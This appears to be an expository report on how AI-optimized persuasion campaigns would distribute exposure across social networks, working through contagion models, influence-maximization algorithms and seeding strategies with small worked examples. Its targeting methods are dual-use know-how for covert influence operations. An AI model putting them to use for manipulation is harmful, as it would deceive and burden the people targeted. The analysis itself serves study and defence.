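# Who is exposed when AI optimizes persuasion in social networks

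## Network position, exposure and what AI can optimize

A persuasion campaign is an organized attempt to change what people believe or do. Health agencies, advertisers, political parties and governments run such campaigns. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign aimed at a population. Some people hear a campaign's message directly, and others hear it from a friend, a colleague or an account they follow. How much of a campaign reaches a person therefore depends partly on their position in a social network, the set of ties through which people talk to, follow and influence one another.

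AI can choose whom a persuasion campaign contacts, write the messages, or do both, and it can revise those choices as responses arrive. Nobody has yet followed such a campaign from the choice of targets to the exposure of people at different positions in a network, so there is only partial evidence about who would receive the most messages.

### Position in a network

A ten-person network is enough to show the main ideas. David Krackhardt, a social network researcher, published it in 1990 to illustrate different measures of a person's importance. The *krackhardt_kite_graph* page in the manual for NetworkX, a software package, lists the ten people's traditional names. Seven people form a tight cluster, and the other three extend from it in a line, like the tail of a kite.

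| Person | Has ties to | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane | Andre, Beverley, Carol, Ed, Fernando, Garth | 6 | 3.7 |
| Fernando | Andre, Carol, Diane, Garth, Heather | 5 | 8.3 |
| Garth | Beverley, Diane, Ed, Fernando, Heather | 5 | 8.3 |
| Andre | Beverley, Carol, Diane, Fernando | 4 | 0.8 |
| Beverley | Andre, Diane, Ed, Garth | 4 | 0.8 |
| Carol | Andre, Diane, Fernando | 3 | 0 |
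| Ed | Beverley, Diane, Garth | 3 | 0 |
| Heather | Fernando, Garth, Ike | 3 | 14 |
| Ike | Heather, Jane | 2 | 8 |
| Jane | Ike | 1 | 0 |

Degree is the number of ties a person has, and Diane has the most. Betweenness is how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people. The last column shows this as the number of pairs, out of the 36 among the other nine people, whose shortest path runs through that person. If a pair has several equally short paths, each counts as an equal fraction of the pair. Heather has half as many ties as Diane, but she has by far the highest betweenness because every route from the cluster to Ike or Jane runs through her.

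A hub is a person with far more ties than most others in the network. The kite, with only ten people, is too small to have a real hub, though Diane comes closest. Online follower networks do have hubs. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) describes a few highly connected hubs among many accounts with comparatively few connections. The periphery consists of people who have few ties, or whose ties are only to others with few, such as Ike and Jane in the kite. *Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (2012) contrasts the periphery with a core whose members have dense ties and tend to lie on short paths through the network. *Community-level core-periphery structures in collaboration networks* (2025) points out that no single definition of either is generally accepted, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of choice, and two studies of "the periphery"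 may describe different people.

A community is a group whose members have many ties to one another and few to outsiders. The cluster of seven would be one. If Jane belonged to a second cluster, Heather and Ike would be the bridge between two communities, though each would still have few ties. Communities often match social groups because people tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *FairSNA*, a survey of fairness in network analysis (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2022), lists homophily among the reasons why methods that use only network structure can treat groups unequally.

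Ties in the kite run both ways, like Facebook friendships, but ties on X run one way, and posts travel from an account to its followers. An account with a million followers that follows only fifty others is well placed to send posts but poorly placed to receive them. Claims about the exposure of "hubs" are therefore unclear unless they specify whether they count followers or accounts followed.

### Simple and complex contagion

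Network researchers call anything that passes from person to person along ties a contagion. In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to pass it on. Lorenzetti and colleagues give gossip, job advice and infectious disease as examples. Complex contagion needs reinforcement from several contacts. It applies to demanding or risky behaviour, such as joining a protest, where people may want to see others they know join first.

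Suppose that one contact is always enough, and that the message starts with Diane. It reaches the rest of the cluster in one step, Heather in two, Ike in three and Jane in four. Suppose instead that people need two contacts who have joined, and that Diane and Garth start. Beverley, Ed and Fernando know both of them and join, followed by Andre, Carol and Heather. The spread then stops, because only one of Ike's contacts has joined. Jane has only one contact, so she could never join this way. Ike has heard about the protest from Heather, so he counts as exposed even though he has not joined.

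*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) defines simple and complex contagion with two probabilities. Each exposure to a contact who has adopted a behaviour gives a person a chance of adopting it too. That chance is p₁ while the number of such contacts is below a threshold, and p₂ once it reaches the threshold. The contagion is simple if p₁ and p₂ are equal and complex if they differ. Repetition helps even a simple contagion. If each exposure carries a 20% chance of adoption, two contacts raise the total chance to 36%. If the chance from the second contact is 80% instead, the total is 84%. Campaigners for a demanding behaviour therefore have a reason to reach the same people several times, preferably through different acquaintances.

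Betweenness loses much of its meaning under complex contagion. Heather, who has the highest betweenness in the kite, cannot spread the protest to Ike by herself. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, argue more generally that standard measures like betweenness treat a single tie as enough for transmission. In their models, the more reinforcement a contagion needs, the more it tends to flow from the periphery into the core. So people with many ties may be better described as receivers of such a contagion than as its source.

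### From contact to harm

Being contacted, seeing a message, being persuaded and being harmed are separate events, and a person can experience some without the others. Contact means that the campaign has chosen someone and sent them a message, but many messages go unseen. Facebook estimated in 2017 that posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran influence operations in the United States, had potentially reached as many as 126 million users. Ortutay and Jalonick (2017), in *AP report*, described Facebook's prepared testimony, in which the company conceded that many of those people may not have seen the posts. They may not have logged in at the time, or they may have looked past the post. Most exposure figures share this weakness, because platforms can record delivery far more easily than attention.

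Persuasion takes more than exposure. In *Maps Without Destinations*, a note on measuring digital influence, Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) observe that people may see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. They test for influence by comparing behaviour with what would have happened without the campaign. A before-and-after comparison is not enough to show this, because opinions can move without a campaign. They did so on some topics in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), a simulation in which language models played the members of a population. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) had already asked for a baseline because "evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect."

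A campaign can harm people without persuading them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what coordinated groups of AI agents might do, describes synthetic harassment that could drive journalists or dissidents out of public life, even if they believe none of it. A campaign can also harm people it never reached, for instance when a rumour persuades their neighbours to shun them. Persuasion can also be harmless or beneficial, as when a health agency convinces people to take an HIV test. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compared six frameworks for analysing disinformation and the responses to it. It found that most of them do not clearly distinguish potential impact, which analysts infer from reach and engagement, from effective impact, meaning actual changes in attitudes or actions.

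### Counting exposure

Direct exposure is receiving a message from the campaign's own accounts, advertisements or agents. Relayed exposure is receiving it from another person who passes it on. The difference matters because a message's effect can depend on its source, path, repetition and the audience's trust, as *IO Factory* (2026) states in describing a simulator of influence campaigns. A claim from an unknown account is easier to dismiss than the same claim from a cousin. Published counts sometimes combine the two types of exposure. Facebook testified that it had directly "served" the Russian posts to 29 million people, but some of them received a post only because a friend had liked it or commented on it.

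Comparing groups by exposure per person can also give a very different result from comparing them by share of total exposure. Suppose the campaign contacts Diane once, and everyone who gets the message posts it once where all their contacts see it. Each person then receives one relayed copy per tie, 36 copies in all. Diane gets six, and Heather, Ike and Jane, who form the tail of the kite, get six between them. Diane and the tail each receive one sixth of the total, but Diane receives three times as much as the average person in the tail. A group's share of exposure equals its share of the population multiplied by the ratio of its average exposure to the overall average. For the tail this is 0.3 × (2 ÷ 3.6), or one sixth.

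Exposure concentration is a third way to report the same counts. It is the share of all exposures that the most exposed part of the population receives. In the kite, the most exposed tenth is Diane, who receives a sixth of the relayed copies. In a large network, the hubs might have by far the highest exposure per person while the many people with few ties receive most of the total.

### Three decisions that AI can optimize

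The oldest of the three decisions is whom to contact. A seed is a person whom a campaign contacts first, hoping the message will spread from there. Mathematicians have studied how to choose seeds on a limited budget, a problem they call influence maximization. The choice of seeds determines who is exposed directly and partly determines who is exposed through others. If Heather does not pass the message on, a campaign that starts with Diane will not reach Ike or Jane, and one that starts with Jane may not reach the cluster.

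Even with the same seeds, a campaign's wording affects exposure, because people pass on some messages and ignore others. A version in one community's idiom may circulate widely inside that community but not beyond it. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to map networks, identify communities and fit appeals to the beliefs and cultural cues of each, which would combine choosing the audience with choosing the words. These choices can also be made separately, as when an advertising system picks the recipients of a text that a person wrote, or a language model writes for a list that a person drew up.

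A campaign that adjusts to feedback can end up concentrating on one group without anyone deciding to target it. Suppose one group replies to 4% of messages and another group of the same size replies to 2%. A campaign that starts by sending both groups the same number of messages, then divides each round in proportion to the last round's replies, will send the more responsive group two thirds of the second round, four fifths of the third and eight ninths of the fourth. If the campaign instead counted new converts and left people alone once they agreed, the same feedback could lead it to people it had not yet tried. Schroeder and colleagues foresee agents running millions of small tests and spreading the winning versions at machine speed, which would fit many such rounds into a short time. Optimization can also misfire, as in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, where the campaign agents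 did not always argue for the side the researchers had assigned them.

### Where the exposure might fall

One might expect exposure to fall on hubs, the people with many ties. Campaigns with small budgets have long sought out well-connected people to spread the word. Saxena and colleagues mention health programmes that target influential community leaders because they cannot reach every person at risk. Where ties run both ways, hubs also have more contacts who might relay messages to them. If this is right, exposure per person should rise with degree (the number of ties a person has) for both direct and relayed messages.

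A campaign that measures success by how many people it persuades has less reason to care how many ties each person has. It would look for the people who are easiest to persuade, whatever their position in the network, and the kind of feedback just described would help find them. Position could still matter indirectly, because like-minded people tend to have ties to one another. The most receptive people may therefore be concentrated in a few communities, and when they relayed the message, it would go to others who had already received it directly.

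The case that isolated people are exposed is more speculative. A contagion that needs two contacts cannot reach Jane, but an AI agent can write to her directly and repeatedly, and someone with few ties has fewer acquaintances to contradict it. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on an operation that used fake personas to promote political narratives for clients. The company concluded that measures of viral spread should be supplemented with others for operations that rely on relationships and community integration. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up that suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues also think that agents could work from the periphery, where early mobilization often begins. But this concerns the senders' position, and if complex contagion does flow toward the core, much of the resulting exposure could be there.

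Finally, nearly everyone might be exposed. Choosing seeds makes sense when contact is expensive, but if AI makes a personal message almost free, a campaign can write to the whole population. Exposure would still be uneven, though less so, because people would still relay the message. If Diane is the only seed in the kite, she receives seven copies, counting the direct one, and Jane receives one. If the campaign writes to all ten people, Diane still receives seven and Jane receives two.

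### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on how targets are chosen comes mainly from mathematical theory and simulation. This work shows who would be selected under a given objective and where messages would spread next, provided that people relay them as the model assumes. Fairness research examines selection and spread by group, mostly for messages that people would want to receive. Case reports on AI-run campaigns are closer to actual practice, but they document what operators attempted better than who received the messages.

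Field experiments on seeding track messages or behaviour through real social ties, so they can show people passing them on, but an AI system seldom picks the seeds. For detected operations, platform records show that messages were delivered and sometimes by what route. In persuasion experiments, researchers decide who gets the message, so the results can show how exposure affects a person but not who would have received the message outside the laboratory.

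The evidence on harm is the most limited. EU DisinfoLab notes that establishing actual impact usually takes research with human subjects that can separate cause from coincidence. Every framework it compared relied on some speculation when assessing impact.

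## Theory: how influence maximization chooses people

Influence maximization is about how a campaign with a limited budget chooses its seeds, the people it targets first. Most of the mathematics deals with the total number of people reached, so seeing who they are takes an extra step.

### From valuable customers to sets of seeds

Direct marketers traditionally judged each customer separately, by whether the expected profit from her purchases would cover the cost of contacting her. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson added her "network value", the profit from other people she might lead to buy, the people they might lead to buy, and so on. A customer whose own purchases would never cover the cost of an offer could then be worth contacting because of her influence on friends, while a reliable buyer might not be if her friends were likely to persuade her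 anyway.

They tried this on a film-recommendation site, using 2.8 million ratings from about 73,000 users to estimate who influenced whom. A few users had very high network values, partly because they had many contacts. They also had to be likely to see the film and like it, and their contacts had to be easily swayed. *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing* (Richardson and Domingos, 2002), a follow-up study of the product-review site Epinions, found that the most valuable customer influenced 784 people and was 23 times as likely to buy as the average person. So even the earliest work selected people for both their network position and their receptiveness.

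The Epinions study used a linear model, in which contacting a person has the same effect whoever else the campaign contacts. Finding the best plan for 75,000 users therefore took only about one second. But a linear model cannot account for two seeds having the same friends. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos addressed this overlap by posing the problem of choosing the best set of k seeds when the value of each seed depends on the others.

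### Two models of spread

Kempe and colleagues used two models that both divide people into active and inactive. The seeds start active, and anyone who becomes active stays active.

In the independent cascade model, each person who becomes active gets one chance to activate each inactive contact. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability for that tie, regardless of what has happened before. Newly active people try their own contacts in the next round, and the process ends when a round passes with no new activations.

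In the linear threshold model, each person gives every contact a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Each person has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and becomes active once the combined weight of their active contacts reaches it. The thresholds are random because the people running the campaign don't know how hard each person is to persuade.

Despite its name, the linear threshold model describes complex contagion poorly. Suppose each contact has a weight of 0.2. One active contact gives a person a 20% chance of becoming active, two give 40% and three give 60%. In an independent cascade with a probability of 0.2 per tie, the figures are 20%, 36% and 49%. If people needed reinforcement, the second contact would add more than the first, but it doesn't in either model.

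The campaign's goal in both models is the expected spread, the average number of people who end up active. Požar (2026), in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, writes it as a sum over everyone in the network:

σ(S) = Σ p_u(S)

Here S is the set of seeds and p_u(S) is the probability that person u becomes active. The campaign maximizes only the sum of these probabilities, so two sets of seeds with the same sum are equally good by this measure, even if they reach entirely different people.

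If the probability assigned to a tie is the chance that a contact receives the message, an active person is one who has been exposed. If it is the chance that the contact adopts a behaviour, the expected spread understates exposure. The example below uses the first meaning.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

A campaign cannot try every possible set, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 seeds from 1,000 people. Kempe and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard in both models, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. They also showed that a simple greedy algorithm always comes reasonably close to the best possible expected spread. It starts with no seeds, calculates how much each person would add to the expected spread, and selects whoever adds most. It then repeats the calculation with that seed included, until the budget runs out.

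The procedure works because seeds have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. If S is a smaller set of seeds contained in a larger set T, then a new seed v adds at least as much to S as to T:

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)

Kempe and colleagues proved this for the independent cascade by tossing a coin for every tie at the start, rather than when a person tries to activate a contact, and keeping only the ties that succeed. A person becomes active exactly when a path of kept ties leads to them from a seed. A new seed therefore adds only the people it can reach along kept ties but the existing seeds cannot. As the set of existing seeds grows, this group can only shrink or stay the same. This holds for every outcome of the coin tosses, so it also holds on average. The proof for linear thresholds is similar, except that each person keeps at most one incoming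 tie, chosen with a probability equal to its weight.

Diminishing returns guarantee that the greedy algorithm achieves a minimum share of OPT, the largest expected spread that k seeds can produce. At any stage, adding all k seeds from an optimal set would raise the expected spread to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, at least one of those seeds alone would close at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and the greedy algorithm selects someone who does at least as well. Each selection therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k selections the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT. The algorithm thus achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT, the formula that *Limitations of Greed* (2020) gives for the linear threshold model. This share is 75% for two seeds and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the number of seeds grows.

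The guarantee fails for complex contagion with fixed thresholds. In the kite network, where people joined the protest only after two contacts had, no single seed would persuade anybody, so the greedy algorithm has no basis for its first choice. Once Diane is a seed, adding Garth brings in seven people, including himself, so the second seed is worth far more than the first, the opposite of diminishing returns. Kempe and colleagues showed that with fixed thresholds such as one half, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result in every network. Confident predictions about the best seeds therefore apply mainly to messages that spread by simple contagion.

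### A thirteen-person example

An example network has three hubs. Hub A has five followers. Hub A2 has four, all of whom also follow A. Hub B has three followers of its own. The other two people, C and D, know only each other. Each tie carries the message with probability 0.5, and the message travels for only one round. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) notes that spread after any fixed number of rounds also has diminishing returns in both models, so the greedy guarantee covers this case.

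A campaign with two seeds might choose the two people with the most followers, A and A2, who are then certain to receive the message. Each of their four shared followers has two chances to receive it and misses both a quarter of the time, so each has a 0.75 probability of receiving it. A's remaining follower has a 0.5 probability. The expected spread is 2 + 4 × 0.75 + 0.5, or 5.5 people.

The greedy algorithm also starts with A, who adds 3.5 people. A2 would have added 3.0 as the first seed but now adds only 2.0, because A may already have reached the shared followers. B adds 2.5 and becomes the second seed, for a total of 6.0. No other pair does better. If the campaign uses a third seed, the algorithm selects A2, who still adds 2.0, compared with 1.5 for C or D. The fourth seed is C or D.

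| Person | Seeds A, A2 (highest degree) | Seeds A, B (greedy) | Seeds A, B, A2 | Seeds A, B, A2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of 4 shared followers | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A's other follower | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of B's 3 followers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Expected spread** | **5.5** | **6.0** | **8.0** | **9.5** |

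With two seeds, the greedy choice leaves A2, C and D with no exposure. A2 has the second-highest degree in the network, but selection depends on how many people a hub can reach that other seeds cannot. C and D add so little reach that they would be chosen only with a larger budget. Iyer and Adamic point out in *When Can Overambitious Seeding Cost You?* that with an unlimited budget, seeding everyone is the best strategy in both classic models, but they also describe products for which it would backfire.

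The expected spread counts each person once, however many copies they receive. A and A2 together deliver 6.5 copies on average, two directly and 4.5 through relaying, while A and B deliver 6.0. Choosing by degree therefore sends more messages to fewer people, and the shared followers receive the repeats. The greedy algorithm avoids this because a second copy adds nothing to the expected spread. If repeated contact is part of the burden, a campaign that maximizes spread burdens the middle of the network less in this respect than one that contacts the biggest hubs.

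Kempe and colleagues saw the same overlap in a much larger network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. With linear thresholds, greedy seeds reached about 18% more people than the highest-degree seeds. Many of the best-connected physicists were clustered together, they explained, so targeting all of them added little. In a simulated independent cascade with a 10% probability per tie, the first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Further hubs added almost nothing, and with more than 12 seeds even random selection did better than selection by degree.

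Depending on the objective, people on the periphery can also be chosen first. Kempe and colleagues let each person be weighted by how much the campaign wants to reach them, and the greedy guarantee still holds. Suppose C and D are undecided voters and the campaign values each of them at five times anyone else. C then adds 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, compared with 3.5 for A, and becomes the first seed. Without weights, maximizing the total tends to favour large groups, and Saxena and colleagues discuss group constraints as a remedy.

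### Finding seeds in large networks

The greedy algorithm needs to know the expected spread of many possible seed sets, and calculating it exactly is very hard. Požar shows that the expected spread is easy to calculate for two rounds of a cascade, but that for three rounds it is as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Kempe and colleagues instead estimated the spread by simulating the cascade 10,000 times for each set they considered, which is far too slow for a network with millions of people.

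Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, found a faster way by working backwards. Rather than asking whom each candidate would reach, their method asks who could have reached a randomly chosen person. It has four steps:

1. Choose one person at random from the whole network.
2. Follow ties backwards from that person, keeping each tie with the probability that it carries the message. Record everyone from whom a path of kept ties leads to the chosen person, as well as the person themselves. This is a reverse-reachable set.
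3. Repeat this many times.
4. Select as a seed whoever appears in the most sets. Discard those sets, select whoever appears in the most of the remaining ones, and continue until the budget runs out.

The method works because a seed appears in a random set exactly when it would have reached the person at the set's root. The probability that a set contains at least one seed is therefore σ(S)/n, where n is the number of people in the network. The share of sets that contain a seed, multiplied by n, estimates the expected spread σ(S).

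Suppose a computer draws 1,300 sets from the thirteen-person network and they match the probabilities exactly, with 100 starting from each person. A appears in the 100 sets that start from A and in half of the 500 that start from A's followers, for a total of 350. A2 appears in 300, B in 250, and C and D in 150 each, so A becomes the first seed. Removing A's 350 sets leaves A2 in only 200 and B still in 250, so B becomes the second. Together, A and B cover 600 of the 1,300 sets, and 13 × 600/1,300 is 6.0, the same answer as before.

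The sets can also be used to estimate the exposure table. Among the sets that start from a particular person, the share that includes a seed estimates that person's chance of being exposed. None of the 300 sets that start from A2, C or D includes A or B. The standard method uses the sets only to estimate the total, but recording where each set started would make it possible to report exposure by person, degree or community with almost no extra work.

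The number of sets needed depends on how far the best seeds could reach. *An Issue in the Martingale Analysis of the Influence Maximization Algorithm IMM* (2018) explains that IMM, a well-known algorithm of this type, keeps doubling the number of sets until it has a reasonable lower estimate of that reach, then calculates how many it needs in total. Until recently, the guaranteed running time of such methods also grew in proportion to the number of seeds. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) removed that dependence, as did *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) independently. Zhang developed the algorithm and proofs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Computing time is therefore less of an obstacle to the large seed budgets at which selection begins to reach the periphery.

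Zhang's speed-up slightly changes who gets chosen. The algorithm fills a few seed positions at random, with better odds for people who have many incoming ties. It does this because including them shortens the backward searches, regardless of how much they add to the spread. If the campaign accepts an error of 0.1 in the guarantee, at most one seed in thirty is chosen this way.

Other fast methods replace sampling with an approximate formula for the spread. The simplest one that Požar tested adds up each seed's effect separately, as Richardson and Domingos did. It would choose A and A2 in the thirteen-person network because it counts a person again for each seed that reaches them. A formula that corrects for this overlap had a median shortfall of 0.644% from the best result that any completed method achieved. Požar's 263 test cases included networks with up to 2.39 million members and 30.62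 million ties. All of them used simulated cascades, so they show that computers can solve the model at this scale, but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

### What learned methods add

The methods described so far follow fixed rules. A learned method instead trains a neural network on many example networks to recognize good seeds in a new one. Its main advantage is speed after training. *Graph Neural Networks for Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (2026) reports a system that was trained on thousands of networks and handles a new one in a single pass through the neural network. Its average error was nearly the same as a greedy method's.

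That system, however, solves a different problem, which is to find a minimum dominating set, the smallest group such that everyone is either in it or tied to a member. In the thirteen-person example, this takes four people: A, A2, B, and either C or D. The system covers the periphery because its goal requires it, and a greedy method with the same goal would have to do so too. In this case, the choice of goal affects who is exposed more than the use of a neural network does.

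Learned methods may have a clearer advantage where people are connected in several ways at once, for instance on different platforms. *Influence Maximization in Multi-layer Social Networks Based on Differentiated Graph Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that converts each person's position in such a network into a list of numbers and uses those numbers to select seeds. The method achieved the highest or nearly the highest spread on every dataset, but on small datasets with few seeds it was only comparable to some of the simpler methods.

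It is hard to tell how much better learned methods are in general. Požar left them out of the main comparison because it is unclear how well they transfer to new networks and how to account for the computation used in training. Požar also tried DeepIM, a prominent example, and could not reproduce its reported performance. So far, there is little reason to expect that replacing a greedy algorithm with a neural network would by itself shift exposure to a different part of the social network.

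### When the ties or probabilities are wrong

Every method above starts with a list of ties and a probability for each one, but a real campaign has neither in full. *Social Media Information Operations* (Zaman and Chen, 2025) treats influence operations as an optimization problem with a budget and stresses that planners must estimate the network and people's opinions and activity from data.

In the thirteen-person network, three different mistakes lead to the same wrong choice. The campaign might believe that a tie carries the message one time in ten when it actually does so one time in two. It might combine data from two platforms without noticing that A's followers on one are A2's followers on the other. Or it might not know that B has any followers. In each case the greedy algorithm selects A and A2. The campaign's expected spread falls only from 6.0 to 5.5, but B goes from certain exposure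 to none, and A2 from none to certain exposure.

If each tie carries the message with probability p, then after A has been selected, A2 adds 1 + 4p(1 − p) people and B adds 1 + 3p. B is the better choice when p is above one quarter. Below that, A2 is better because A and A2 seldom both reach the same follower. Above three quarters, C or D also overtakes A2 for third place. A campaign that maximizes spread therefore turns to the periphery sooner when people pass messages on more readily.

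Missing ties may do less damage than expected if they are missing at random. Richardson and Domingos deleted ties at random from the Epinions network, planned a campaign using the remaining ties, and tested the plan on the full network. With 5% of the ties, the plan achieved 69% of the extra profit that knowing the full network would have brought. They explained that a person whom many others trust will usually still look well trusted in a random sample. They left biased samples, which are probably more realistic, for future work. Someone who seldom posts, or who talks to friends mostly offline, will appear more isolated than they are. If the data omit C and D altogether, the algorithm will never select them, whatever the budget.

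Collecting more data can add to this bias. When Richardson and Domingos simulated a company that paid customers to name the people they trusted, the best approach was to question those who already seemed most influential. When the company questioned 10% of customers, this approach gained almost three times as much as questioning people at random. A campaign that used it would learn most about the people around the hubs it already knew.

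A campaign can also choose people without a map of the network. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, which is called the friendship paradox. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) reviews seeding strategies that use this by picking people at random and then contacting someone each of them knows or follows. In the kite, a random person has 3.6 ties on average, and a random contact of a random person has 3.9. The gap is much wider in networks with real hubs, so a campaign may still target hubs without knowing who they are.

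A campaign that knows only part of the network may instead plan by community. *Influence Maximization in Networks* (Jeong and Shin, 2021) models a planner who wants to move opinions towards a target among people who average the opinions of those around them. The best plan depends on people's network positions, their current opinions and the target. A planner who does not know the individual ties in a large network can still approximate the best plan well by dividing the network into clusters. Exposure would then differ more between communities than within them.

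The assumed probabilities can determine whether hubs or peripheral people appear more exposed. Kempe and colleagues noted that when every tie has the same probability, people with many ties are also easier to reach. At 10% per tie, someone with 50 contacts who all relay the message has a 99.5% chance of receiving it, compared with 27% for someone with three. The researchers therefore also tested a version in which the probability of each incoming tie is 1 divided by the recipient's number of ties. This changes the chances to 64% for the person with 50 contacts and 70% for the person with three. If relayed exposure rises with the number of ties in a simulation, that result may therefore come from the simulation's assumption about how attention works. Only data on real messages can show which assumption is more accurate.

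## Theory and simulation: what changes when contact is cheap

Influence maximization assumes a budget that covers only a few seeds, so it matters a great deal who they are. When contact costs little, a campaign can instead contact more people and choose them less carefully, and several results suggest that this often works just as well. The campaign would then directly expose ordinary members of the network rather than a few well-placed ones.

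### A few more seeds at random

*Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) measures the value of knowing a network by how many more people a campaign must contact at random to do as well as one that selects the best possible seeds. It finds that under the independent cascade model, across a broad range of random networks, either a few more random seeds are enough or even the best seeds do not spread the message far.

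A star network shows why. One person in the centre is tied to many others, who are tied to no one else, and each tie carries the message with probability 0.5. Starting with the centre reaches half of the others. A single random seed will almost certainly be one of the others, who informs the centre only half the time, so the campaign reaches a quarter of them on average. With five random seeds, the centre misses the message only if all five fail to pass it on, which happens one time in 32, so the campaign reaches about 97% as many people as it would by starting with the centre. The centre also receives 2.5 copies on average, compared with one if the campaign had started there, so a campaign that ignores network position can expose a hub to more messages than one that targets it.

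Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi's 2018 draft gives detailed conditions for the result. If ties form at random, people have d ties on average, and each tie carries the message with probability c, then an informed person passes the message to about c × d others.

- If c × d is above 1, random seeding with s + x seeds does at least as well as the best s seeds in the limit of very large networks. The number of extra seeds, x, has to grow with the network, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.
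- If c × d is 1 or less, even the best s seeds reach a vanishing share of a large network.

In both cases s must be small compared with n/log n, where n is the size of the population. The condition is different for networks with hubs, and depends on a number b that is lower when ties are more unequally distributed. If b is 2 or less, the result holds for any fixed c, because random seeds are likely to include contacts of the hubs. If b is above 2, c × d must exceed (b − 1)(b − 2), where d is now the smallest expected number of ties. With b = 2.5 and d = 5, for example, each tie must carry the message more than 15% of the time.

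The proof uses a planner who knows in advance which ties will carry the message, which no real campaign could know. If only those ties are kept and c × d is above 1, a large share of the population forms one connected group, and everyone else belongs to tiny groups. A message seeded anywhere in the large group reaches all of it. When c × d is 1.5, the large group contains about 58% of the population, and five random seeds all miss it only about once in 80 attempts. Once one seed is in the large group, choosing seeds better can add only tiny groups.

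The choice of seeds therefore has little effect on who ends up exposed. Exposure depends mainly on whether a person belongs to the large group, and people with more ties are more likely to belong. If people have ten ties on average and each tie carries the message 15% of the time, someone with three ties has a 24% chance of belonging, someone with ten has a 60% chance and someone with twenty has an 84% chance. Random seeding spreads direct exposure evenly, but relayed exposure still rises with the number of ties, as long as every tie is equally likely to carry the message.

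Simulations suggest that the number of extra seeds is small in practice too. In a random network of 1,000 people with c × d at 1.5, Akbarpour and colleagues found that seven random seeds reached at least 95% as many people as the all-knowing planner's best five. They also simulated part of Facebook's friendship network, with nearly 4,000 people and a 5% chance of passing the message along each tie. Ten random seeds produced a larger cascade there than eleven chosen for "diffusion centrality", a measure of how widely a message from each person would spread in a given time. The central seeds reached many of the same people, while random seeds sometimes landed in small groups outside the well-connected core.

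Random seeding does worse when a campaign has little time. In a model of how news of a microfinance programme spread through Indian villages, random seeding needed 3 to 13 extra seeds to match central seeding after one or two rounds of communication, but always fewer than 7 after four rounds. A campaign with a near deadline, such as an election, therefore has more reason to contact hubs directly.

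### What a network map is worth

Mapping a network is worthwhile only if the map costs less than the extra contacts it would save. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would take more than eight months and cost about $190,000, or roughly $1,580 per village. In the microfinance model, eleven random seeds came within 5% of ten central ones, so the map would pay for itself only if contacting one more household cost more than $1,580. With five central seeds, random seeding needed three extra, so the break-even cost was about $530 per contact. A text message or an automated conversation would cost far less than either figure.

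If a map of the network is already available, even a small gain from better selection may be worth having. A platform knows who follows whom, and a campaign can sometimes read public follower lists. A planner without a full map can still learn part of it. In *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues developed methods that ask a limited number of questions about a network before choosing seeds. Their framework lets a planner compare the benefit of another question with that of another seed. Cheaper contact strengthens the case for adding seeds, while cheaper data does the same for asking questions. AI could plausibly reduce both costs, so it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

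### A little outside influence

Even random seeding leaves most of the spreading to social ties. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, simulated what happens when people can also hear about something from outside the network. At each step, a person who has not yet adopted a product or behaviour does so with this probability:

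α + β × (share of the person's contacts who have already adopted)

Here α is the strength of outside influence, such as advertising or mass media, which is the same for everyone, and β is the strength of word of mouth. If α is 0.1% and β is 10%, someone with one adopter among four contacts has a 2.6% chance of adopting in the next step. Because the formula uses the share of contacts who have adopted, one adopter has less effect on a person with many ties than on a person with few. The independent cascade model does not make this adjustment, so the case against targeting hubs does not depend on a single assumption about attention.

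The researchers started each simulation with either the person with the highest betweenness or someone chosen at random, and timed how long it took half the network to adopt. They used artificial networks, two email networks and a Twitter network of about 532,000 accounts. Without outside influence, starting with the central person was more than twice as fast as starting with a random one in an artificial network with strong hubs, and about ten times as fast in the email networks. In a "small world" network, where people have similar numbers of ties, the choice of starting person made almost no difference.

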